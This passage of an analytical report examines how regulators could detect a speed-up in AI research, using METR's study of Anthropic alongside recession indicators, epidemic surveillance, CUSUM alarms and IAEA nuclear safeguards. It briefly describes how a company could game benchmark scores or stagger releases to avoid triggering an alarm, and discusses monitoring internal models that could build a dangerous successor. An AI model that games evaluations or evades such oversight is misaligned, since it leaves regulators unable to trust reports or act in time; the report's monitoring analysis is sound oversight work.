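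The objection about spending is stronger than METR's finding on training compute might suggest, because training is only one use of chips. Ball points out that Anthropic's AI agents write software, design experiments, generate data and analyse results using inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Every frontier company has greatly expanded its inference compute since METR's baseline period.

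Compared with a company that had no capable models, the gain still counts as AI's contribution, because Anthropic could not otherwise have turned those chips into research work. But the gain also depends on how much the company spends. If Anthropic stopped adding chips for its agents, their contribution might stop growing even though the models remained as good. METR saw figures for the agents' spending over time, so it may have accounted for this, but the public cannot tell.

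Another dispute is about what the scores measure. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify them, following goals that managers have set. Ramez Naam found that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than benchmark forecasts implied, which is a reason to doubt that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of the work. METR acknowledges that the link is uncertain.

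Anthropic also computes its own AECI scores, and Forecasting AI Futures suggests that the company may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch's. It reports that Naam used a Claude Opus model as a common reference to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale. If Anthropic scored that Opus model four points higher than Epoch did, for example, an analyst could subtract four points from Mythos Preview's score. This corrects for an error that is the same for every model, but such an error would not affect METR's result, because adding four points to every score leaves the slope unchanged. The acceleration would be overstated only if Anthropic had tuned its newer models to the tests more than its older ones. Epoch could check this by scoring the same models itself, but not for models that Anthropic keeps internal.

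Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts most of these limitations but still considers the central finding significant, which seems fair. The objections are good reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, but they do not explain why Anthropic's newest models would remain so far above the old trend if nothing had changed.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

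Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. Examples of weak recursion include smiths using iron tools to make more iron and engineers using software to write software. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR's interviews support this view. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though they also saw early signs of autonomous contributions.

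Weak recursion could still produce very fast progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues examine when it would. They set aside the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" and ask whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI is enough to speed up AI progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs" such as human labour and training compute. They represent AI development as a graph in which outputs feed back as inputs. For each of their models, they derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration using elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another.

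A simplified version with a single loop shows how such a condition works. Suppose staff and chips stay fixed, and let:

- a be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable
- b be the percentage by which the growth rate of capability rises when research effort rises by 1%
- c be the percentage by which that growth rate falls, for the same effort, when AI is already 1% more capable, because the easiest improvements are gone

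Progress then keeps accelerating if a × b > c. With a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the product is 0.4, so each advance makes the next come faster. If b were 0.3, the product would be 0.24, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding staff or chips.

In the simplified version, full automation of research does not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration. Even if every improvement in AI translated fully into research effort (a = 1), progress would slow if b were smaller than c. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers have treated full automation as sufficient. Full automation is not necessary either, since a company could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while people still directed all of its research.

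METR's 1.9 is not enough to determine which side of the condition Anthropic is on, because the company was hiring staff and buying chips throughout the year. One would expect a doubled rate from a self-sustaining loop in its early stages, but also from a weaker loop supported by continued spending. Telling them apart would require estimating a, b and c from records of how research effort and algorithms changed over time. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are probably among the most useful of these records.

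METR looked for limits that might end the acceleration. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can check less of it than of the AECI figures.

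### A year from change to confirmation

According to METR, "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR dated the faster rate from October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, about 13 months later. At 1.9 times the old rate, those 13 months produced about as much progress as two years would have before.

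Anthropic had a good idea of the change sooner. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using figures in the private version of the company's August risk report. Six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The August figure still came ten months after the change began.

METR's study took less than three of the 13 months, so a faster study would not have removed most of the delay. Outsiders could have started earlier, but the gap above the old trend would have been smaller and harder to detect. A company that speeds up from 14 to 26 points a year is only three points ahead of its old trend after three months, about half as far as Mythos Preview alone was above the trend.

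The delay was probably shorter for the part of the acceleration that AI caused, because METR thinks other factors played a large role at the start. But a regulator who needed proof that AI caused it would have had to wait for the same report. A government that received the report on 5 November and needed six months to respond would have had a measure in effect in May 2027, about 19 months after the acceleration began.

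## Deciding when a noisy indicator has changed

About 13 months after Anthropic began to speed up, METR established that it had. Economists and epidemiologists face similar delays, and both have methods for acting on late or noisy data without raising an alarm at every fluctuation.

### Dating and detecting recessions

In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs monthly figures such as employment, income and industrial production, without using a formula. It announced on 1 December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007.

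The figures conflicted for much of that year. Payroll employment had fallen every month since the peak, but gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, rose in the first and second quarters of 2008 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, 2008). Early figures can also be wrong. In January 2002, the available GDP data gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year the revised data showed three successive quarters of decline in 2001 (Michaillat, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, 2025).

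Since 1978 the committee has announced peaks 4 to 12 months late, with an average delay of about 7 months. Two of the six recessions had ended by the time it announced that they had begun. It takes even longer to confirm a recovery, about 15 months on average. In return for the wait, the committee has never had to change a date it announced. A regulator who wanted that much certainty might take twice as long to lift a measure as to impose it.

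Policymakers who cannot wait for the committee use simpler rules. The economist Claudia Sahm created the best-known one in 2019 as a trigger for government stimulus, so it is a close relative of the triggers proposed for AI. The definition that Sahm gives in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* comes to this:

Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

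A reading of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has started. Averaging over three months stops one bad month from triggering the rule but makes it slower. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, found that the rule detected the nine recessions between 1960 and 2022 an average of 2.1 months after they started.

The rule signalled a recession in the summer of 2024. Unemployment averaged 4.13% from May to July, against a low of 3.60% a year earlier, so the indicator stood at 0.53. On the day the July figures came out, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm did not think a recession had begun. A few days earlier, she had argued that immigration and the pandemic had changed the labour supply, and that her rule was probably overstating the weakness of the job market (Fortune, 2024). Unemployment can rise when more people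 start looking for work, even if employers are not cutting jobs. No recession followed, and by June 2026 the indicator had fallen to 0.07.

The signal in July also depended on rounding. The official indicator uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place, but Michaillat and Saez calculated that unrounded rates gave 0.49, just under the threshold. They find no false alarms between 1960 and 2022, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) counts one in November 1976, probably because of the same difference in rounding. The Congressional Research Service also notes that no theory explains why 0.5 should be the right number. Economists chose it because it fitted past American recessions. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the same rule identifies only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions. An AI regulator who derived a threshold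 from Anthropic's data should therefore not assume that it would work at Google.

### Making a rule faster without more false alarms

Michaillat and Saez tried to improve on the Sahm rule by adding job vacancies, which fall when a recession starts. They calculated how far unemployment had risen from its recent low and how far vacancies had fallen from their recent high, and used whichever change was smaller. Their indicator therefore rises only if both measures worsen. Although it has to wait for the second measure, their rule detected recessions after 0.8 months on average, compared with 2.1 for the Sahm rule. It was faster because the two measures tend to give misleading readings at different times, so the combined indicator has less noise, and Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 without adding false alarms.

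If an AI policy trigger required both agent spending and benchmark scores to rise, a regulator could set a lower threshold for each than would be safe for either measure alone.

Michaillat and Saez also used two thresholds to express uncertainty. Their rule gives no signal below 0.3 and a 100% probability of recession above 0.8, and the probability rises linearly in between. In August 2024 the reading was 0.54, which gave a probability of 48%. No recession followed, but 48% was still a better answer than a plain yes.

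The two-threshold rule had fitted every recession since 1929 but was wrong in 2024. Michaillat later examined why a good record is a poor guide. He built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancy data and found 1,028 that would have detected all 15 recessions since 1929 with no false alarms. He then tested 34 methods of choosing among them on past episodes that had not been used to make the choice. Choosing the rules with the earliest first warnings gave the worst results, because a rule that warns very early in old data may have done so by luck. The procedure he chose would have warned of the six recessions since 1978 an average of 5.2 months before the committee's announcement, with one false alarm, in 2023–2024.

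Analysts of AI have far less history to test against. Epoch found a speed-up in 2024 and METR found another at Anthropic from October 2025. Thousands of rules would fit these two events perfectly, so a perfect fit would be very weak evidence that a rule is reliable.

### Leading indices and nowcasts

The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten measures into its Leading Economic Index to help predict recessions. In *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, published in December 2022, Ozyildirim (2022) used the index to project that a recession would begin around the end of that year or in early 2023. Burns (2024) reported for Reuters that the Conference Board had first warned of a recession in July 2022 and repeated the warning every month until February 2024, while output, jobs and consumer spending grew at above-trend rates. A government that had tied a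 costly measure to the index would have kept the measure in force for about a year and a half without a recession.

Leading indicators can also miss a recession. Michaillat cites a model based on interest rates that put the probability of recession at 50% in April 2007 and at 0.1% in August 2008, the recession's eighth month.

Giannone, Reichlin and Banbura, in *Nowcasting*, define nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. The official GDP figure for a quarter arrives weeks after the quarter ends, but economists can estimate it earlier from monthly data such as retail sales. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta does this with a model called GDPNow. Between 2011 and 2022, its last growth estimate before each official release was wrong by 0.82 percentage points on average, according to the Atlanta Fed. If the economy were growing at an annual rate of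 0.5%, an error of that size could make it seem to be shrinking.

An analyst could estimate a company's current AI progress from monthly figures on agent spending or experiments, without waiting for the next AI model. The Atlanta Fed could check its model of current GDP growth against 45 quarters of official figures. Checking an AI estimate the same way would require a similar record of monthly figures and later capability scores, but METR has studied only one company over one change of pace.

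### Epidemics and late reports

Epidemiologists often look for early signs of an outbreak in data that don't depend on people seeing a doctor. In spring 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues at Yale University measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut. Virus levels in the sludge changed 1 to 4 days before hospital admissions did, and 6 to 8 days before positive tests did when tests were counted by the date officials reported them. When tests were counted by the date people took them, the lead was only 0 to 2 days, so most of the apparent lead over testing was the time it took to process and report tests. Scores for a company's internal models would lead the public indices for the same reason, and faster disclosure would remove much of that lead.

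Symptoms are another early source of data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts patients who visit clinics with flu-like illness, without waiting for laboratory results, but publishes the counts after a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the same figure with a delay of about a day.

Google Flu Trends worked well at first but underestimated the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual season. After Google revised the model, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, as David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014. They suspected that changes to Google's search engine had led people to make more flu-related searches, and that news coverage may have had a similar effect. The relationship between searches and flu had changed since Google fitted the model. They also found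 that three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Flu Trends did, and that combining the two worked better than either alone.

The same thing could happen to a measure such as agents' share of computing power. If the company changed its default tools so that every search of its code started an agent, the measure would rise even if the research stayed the same. A regulator can guard against this by regularly comparing quick indicators with a slower, more reliable one and refitting the model when they diverge.

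Epidemiologists also correct for cases that exist but have not yet reached the official count:

estimated cases = cases reported so far ÷ share usually reported by this point

If officials have received 40 reports for last week, and they usually have half by now, the estimate is 80. The method assumes delays have not changed. If laboratories are overwhelmed and only 40% of cases have been reported, the true number is 100, and the correction understates the outbreak just as it is getting worse. The estimate is also less reliable for the most recent days. If officials usually have 5% of reports by now and four have arrived, the estimate is again 80, but a fifth report would raise it to 100.

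Analysts can estimate the number of unreleased AI models in the same way as unreported cases. Suppose that companies usually release half of their new models within three months of first using them. An analyst who sees three models from the last quarter would then estimate that six exist. For an index of the best model, the analyst would instead add the progress made during the release delay. With a three-month delay and normal progress of 15 points a year, the best internal model should be 3.75 points ahead of the best public one.

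This correction cannot detect an acceleration, because it assumes a rate of progress. If the pace has doubled, the true gap is 7.5 points, and the analyst cannot see the difference until the models are released. Companies also choose how long to delay a release, and they may keep a model internal because it is unusually capable, whereas medical laboratories do not hold back test results for being alarming. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never be released, and a correction based on past delays cannot account for them. Epidemiologists estimate unreported infections by testing a random sample of people, and the closest equivalent for AI is to have an inspector examine a company's internal models.

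### Adding up small deviations

Once a regulator has a series of figures, it needs a rule for when they have changed. The simplest is to sound an alarm when one reading is extreme, but this ignores several moderately high readings in a row. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds them up. For an AI index measured once a quarter:

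new sum = old sum + (gain this quarter − normal gain) ÷ noise − allowance

If the sum falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. If it rises above a chosen limit, the alarm sounds. The allowance makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed, and is usually set to half the size of the change the analyst wants to detect. Noise here means the standard deviation of quarterly gains, a measure of how far they usually are from their average.

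Suppose an index normally rises 3.75 points a quarter, with noise of 2 points, and the rate then doubles to 7.5. The increase of 3.75 points is 1.875 noise units, so the allowance, which is half of that, is about 0.94. The table shows five invented quarters in which the rate doubles after the second.

| Quarter | Gain | Deviation in noise units | After allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
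| 1 | 5.0 | 0.63 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.88 | −1.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.13 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 2.81 |

With a limit of 2, the alarm sounds in the fifth quarter, three quarters after the last normal quarter. With a limit of 1, it sounds in the third quarter.

A lower limit also causes more false alarms. The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation for the average number of quarters until an alarm:

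quarters until alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average deviation minus the allowance, and b is the limit plus 1.166. Before the change, the average deviation is zero and Δ is −0.94, so the formula gives the time between false alarms. After the change, Δ is +0.94 and the formula gives the detection delay.

| Limit | Average delay after the pace doubles | Average time between false alarms |
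|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 quarters | 30 quarters (7.5 years) |
| 2 | 2.8 quarters | 211 quarters (53 years) |
| 3 | 3.9 quarters | 1,400 quarters (350 years) |

Each extra quarter of delay makes false alarms about seven times rarer. For comparison, testing each quarter separately, with one false alarm in 211 quarters, would take about 4.2 quarters to detect the doubling.

Based on these numbers, 13 months was probably longer than necessary. A regulator using a limit of 2 would detect a doubling after about eight and a half months if it had a company's internal scores. With public scores that arrived three months late, it would need nearly a year.

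A regulator would probably watch several companies, which makes false alarms more common. With five companies and a limit of 1, there would be a false alarm at one of them about every six quarters. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to questions for the company. The regulator could also apply both limits to the same sum, much as Michaillat and Saez use two thresholds, and ask questions at 1 but require stronger evidence before doing anything burdensome.

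### Where the calculation breaks down

Siegmund's formula relies on assumptions that are not quite true of AI: the analyst knows the normal rate and the noise, quarterly gains are independent and follow a bell curve, and the pace doubles all at once.

The baseline is the most serious problem. If an analyst estimates the normal gain from eight quarters of data, with noise of 2, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.7 points a quarter. If the true normal gain is 0.7 points higher than the estimate, a limit of 2 produces a false alarm every 52 quarters instead of every 211. The noise is also hard to estimate from so few readings. If the noise is really 4, and the analyst adjusts the allowance to match, a limit of 2 takes 4.6 quarters to detect a doubling and produces a false alarm every 35 quarters.

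The rule also takes much longer to detect a change smaller than the one it was built for. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's estimate when it included models from all developers, a rule with a limit of 2 would take more than 15 quarters on average to detect the change. An analyst who wants to catch smaller changes can reduce the allowance, but must then accept more false alarms or raise the limit.

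The readings are uneven because companies release few models. If a company releases nothing in one quarter and makes up for it with a gain of 7.5 points in the next, the sum reaches 0.94, just under a limit of 1, although the average pace has not changed. A single model far above the trend has a stronger effect. If the 5.8-point gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's old trend had opened in one quarter, the sum would have risen from zero to 1.96, past a limit of 1 and just short of 2. It would have returned to zero after another quarter without a better model. Checking whether the sum stays high is therefore a reasonable way to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change, but it takes at least one more release.

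Switching benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Economists usually handle this kind of break by overlapping the old and new series. Michaillat's vacancy rate, for example, joins newspaper advertising data to a modern survey of employers by scaling the older figures to match the newer ones where the two series meet. An AI index could do the same by scoring several models on both the old and new benchmarks before switching. This would not help if models had already saturated the old benchmarks.

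An AI company controls its own scores and can game them, which is seldom a problem for economists because no single employer controls the unemployment rate. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could spread the release of a big improvement over three quarters, and one that wanted to impress investors could train its models on tasks resembling the benchmark. The CUSUM rule treats the resulting scores as accurate in both cases. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some of the test tasks secret and dating each score from a model's first internal use.

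### Which AI indicators lead

An economist would call an indicator leading only if it had turned before several past recessions and had seldom turned without one. No AI indicator has met that standard. The evidence so far comes from the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR dates from October 2025.

| Indicator | When it moved | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of speeding up training code | Claude passed the human mark between May 2025 and April 2026 | May have come before or after the acceleration began |
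| AI's share of Anthropic's merged code | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% by May 2026 | Began rising before the acceleration |
| Share of research that AI leads at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Rose after the acceleration began |
| Agent-workdays at OpenAI | Under one per human workday before June 2026, 3.1 in August | Nothing yet, since nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI's pace |
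| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Anthropic's figures are secret | Coincident, because it measures progress itself |

Chan and colleagues call capability tests leading indicators of AI's potential to do research. This is true almost by definition, because a company cannot hand over a task that its models cannot do. The broader claim that the tests are leading indicators of an acceleration does not follow, because acceleration also depends on whether the company uses the models and whether those tasks were holding up its research.

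Of the usage measures, the share of merged code is the strongest candidate for an early warning of acceleration. But METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the early rise in AI-written code may not have caused the first part of the speed-up. Usage measures can at most give early warning of accelerations that AI causes, so none of them could have predicted the 2024 acceleration, to which AI contributed little.

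The price of renting AI chips could also serve as an indicator. Todd argues that as AI workers become more useful, the price of the computing power that runs them should rise towards the value of their work. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by about 30% in the four months before his spring 2026 article. These prices are public, and a single company would struggle to manipulate them. But they also rise when ordinary customers buy more AI coding tools, and Todd thinks the recent increase may be temporary.

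The most promising indicator is not public. METR calculated its value as 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which Anthropic had written nearly three months before METR published its own estimate. That is one success, and Anthropic has not released the data outsiders would need to check whether the indicator also rose when progress did not.

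## Detection deadlines in nuclear safeguards

A regulator needs to decide how often to collect data, as well as how to read it when it is noisy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses inspections, measurements and seals, known as safeguards, to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It bases its inspection schedule on how fast a country could turn the material into a bomb. Its deadlines are among the few that a regulator has openly derived from how quickly a danger could develop.

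### From a quantity to an inspection schedule

The IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. Some critics still think they are too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

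Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested all the other parts. Conversion time excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb.

The IAEA calls these deadlines timeliness detection goals. It set them at one month, three months and one year in the 2001 edition of its glossary. The last column of the table shows roughly how many inspections a year each goal implies.

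| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month | 12 |
| Their pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | One month | 12 |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months | 4 |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year | 1 |

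Irradiated fuel has been inside a reactor and is so radioactive that a country needs a shielded plant to extract the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium takes longest to convert for use in a weapon because a country must first enrich it further.

Inspectors also have to decide how thoroughly to look. Detection probability is the chance that they would notice if a given amount were missing. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief would have to empty five to get 8 kg. The IAEA commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of picking at least one of the emptied cans, for which inspectors would have to open 5, 13 or 37 cans respectively. The real chance is lower if their instruments sometimes fail to detect that a can has been emptied. The IAEA usually keeps the false alarm rate of its statistical tests at about 1%, because somebody has to investigate every alarm.

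### The argument over timely warning

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, argued in the 1970s that a diversion must be detected early enough for others to respond. He criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation* (Krepon, 2009) quotes his complaint that the treaty asserts an "inalienable right" of all countries to peaceful nuclear energy. A government could use that right to build up plutonium under full inspection and break the rules only in the last days before it had a bomb. Inspectors might then report the violation accurately but too late for anyone to respond.

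A 1978 US law requires officials, before approving certain transfers of plutonium, to consider whether they would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other country could make a bomb. This standard is stricter than the IAEA's goals, which concern only detection.

Henry Sokolski, whom Wohlstetter mentored, went on to run the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. One of its papers, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, criticizes the IAEA by its own standard, quoting its statement that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The goal for plutonium metal doesn't meet that standard. A country that took metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts within ten days, about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The other detection goals are also at least as long as the top of their conversion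 ranges. Under the timing condition, usable warning is therefore negative for metal and at best zero for irradiated fuel, apart from any time that transport and assembly add.

The IAEA can reply that it also aims to deter. It does not claim absolute assurance, and a government may hold back if it faces a fair risk of early discovery. Unpredictable visits raise that risk. If inspectors come once a month on a known date, a country can always choose ten days without a visit. If they come at random times, still once a month on average, the chance of at least one visit in any given ten days is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28%. With random visits averaging once a week, it is about 76%. The chance of detection is somewhat lower, because inspectors may miss a violation when they visit.

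The IAEA has also moved away from a uniform schedule. In the 1990s it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries whose declared sites it had been inspecting. Its member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Since then the IAEA has developed a separate approach for each country. Its staff work out how the country could plausibly acquire one significant quantity in metal form, and choose the type and frequency of inspections accordingly. They also consider six factors, including the country's technical abilities and its record of cooperation. Where the IAEA has concluded that all of a country's material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect some sites less often.

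The IAEA revised its glossary to reflect the change. The 2001 edition defined detection time as the longest period that might pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a bomb, and drops the entry that listed the three goals. The new approach lets inspectors focus on the countries with the shortest paths to a bomb, but it does not create warning time in a country that already holds plutonium metal.

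### Working back from the response in Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers took the opposite route. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated Iran's at two to three months before the agreement and wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to detect a breakout and respond to it. The calculation runs backwards from the response:

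required breakout time = detection delay + disclosure delay + response time

For example, if inspectors needed a month to notice and governments needed two months to agree on the facts, a year would leave nine months for sanctions or military preparations.

After fixing the total, the negotiators limited what Iran could lawfully own. The agreement capped its stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, at no more than 3.67% uranium-235. That much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to enrich most of the material for a bomb from natural uranium. The agreement also limited the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which made this slow. Better inspections alone could not have produced a year of warning, because they shorten only the detection delay.

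The agreement is now defunct, and Iran's enriched uranium stock grew beyond the agreement's limits. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to about 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هسته‌ایش گزارش دهد»* reports that, by the IAEA's measure, the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

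Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily, far more often than a one-month goal requires, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA halted its verification work when the attacks started and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, according to the text of its latest report, published by Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran then suspended cooperation by law. A September 2025 agreement on resuming inspections lasted until November, when Iran declared it void.

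In that report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the highly enriched uranium. Seventeen months had passed, against a goal of one month for such material. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, a day before they were due to visit. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) adds that the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion, but this is not evidence that diversion has occurred.

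The IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, about 15 months after inspectors lost access. A year of warning would have been too short for a diplomatic response that slow. The comparison is imperfect because the bombing had damaged the plants, which may have made the matter seem less urgent, and because the countries that used force did not wait for the board.

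### A counterpart for research models

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds it plausible that nuclear and AI verification share several problems. In both, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, outwit well-funded opponents and track dual-use items across a whole country. The paper concerns treaties between states, but a national regulator could apply the same sequence of steps to a model that a company uses in its own research.

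| Nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for AI research |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | A model above a set score on research tests, plus enough chips to run thousands of copies |
| Material usable directly in a bomb | A model that already runs experiments for the company |
| Material that needs further processing | Chips, and weaker models that the company would have to train further |
| Conversion time | Time from the model's first research use to a successor with the feared ability |
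| Inspection | Check of access lists, computing records and a sample of the agents' work |

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and the agency acts on that amount without proof that a particular government could make a bomb from it. This wording is worth copying for AI, where the equivalent threshold would be the level of ability and computing power at which evaluators could no longer rule out that a model could build a dangerous successor.

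The conversion time should also assume that the company is prepared, with chips reserved, data collected and training code tested. Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training about six weeks apart. A dangerous successor would probably take more than one such step, so suppose it takes four, or 24 weeks. If a regulator copied the IAEA and set the reporting interval equal to the conversion time, a company could start using a model just after one report, and the next would arrive with the successor finished. A regulator who wants time to act has to subtract everything that follows the event:

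longest reporting interval = conversion time − time to file − time to check − response time

If the company takes two weeks to file its report, the regulator takes two weeks to check it, and a measure takes 12 weeks to bring into force, the longest safe interval for a 24-week conversion time is 24 − 2 − 2 − 12 = 8 weeks. The table gives the result for other conversion times, and for an order under existing powers that takes two weeks.

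| Assumed conversion time | Interval with a 12-week response | Interval with a 2-week response |
|---|---|---|
| 48 weeks | 32 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 24 weeks | 8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 12 weeks | None is short enough | 6 weeks |
| 6 weeks | None is short enough | 0 (report each new use as it happens) |

The quarterly reports that California's law allows would be frequent enough for a 24-week conversion time if the response took two weeks, but not if it took 16. If the conversion time were 12 weeks, a 16-week response would be four weeks late even if the company reported immediately. The regulator would then have to require notice before a model's first research use, or limit that use in advance, as the Iran agreement limited uranium.

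At some nuclear fuel factories, operators send details of their receipts, stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, and inspectors arrive at random with little notice to check the reports. An AI company could similarly record each day which models had access to research systems and how much computing power their agents used. If the company could not edit old entries, the regulator could check a random sample. By the same calculation as for the plutonium cans, inspectors would have to check 37 of 100 entries to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of five false ones.

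Nuclear inspections can also be designed to protect trade secrets. Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and useful to anyone who wants a bomb, so at some enrichment plants the IAEA has agreed to a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation and take samples without learning how the centrifuges work. Inspectors at an AI company could similarly compare the electricity and chips in use with the declared amounts without seeing any training code.

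The staffing is also feasible. For large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA's standard agreement caps routine inspection at 30 × √(kilograms held or processed in a year) person-days a year. A plant that handled 8,000 kg could receive up to about 2,700 person-days, or nine person-years as the IAEA counts them. METR's six embedded evaluators at Anthropic are fewer than this maximum for one very large plutonium plant, but not far fewer.

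### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they safeguard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

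The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because plutonium is hard to count in bulk. Inspectors compare the stock that should be present with the stock they find:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in the material accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passed through between two stocktakes, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Somebody could remove enough for a bomb without leaving a suspicious gap in the accounts, so inspectors also need cameras, seals and visits.

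The material balance equation does not work for software. If a thief copies a model, the original stays where it was and the material unaccounted for is zero. The copy could reach another country within hours. But running thousands of copies takes a large data centre, and inspectors can count chips. Like low-enriched uranium, chips have many uses and need further work before they become dangerous. A regulator who tracked chips would know how much research a company's models could do, but not how much they were doing.

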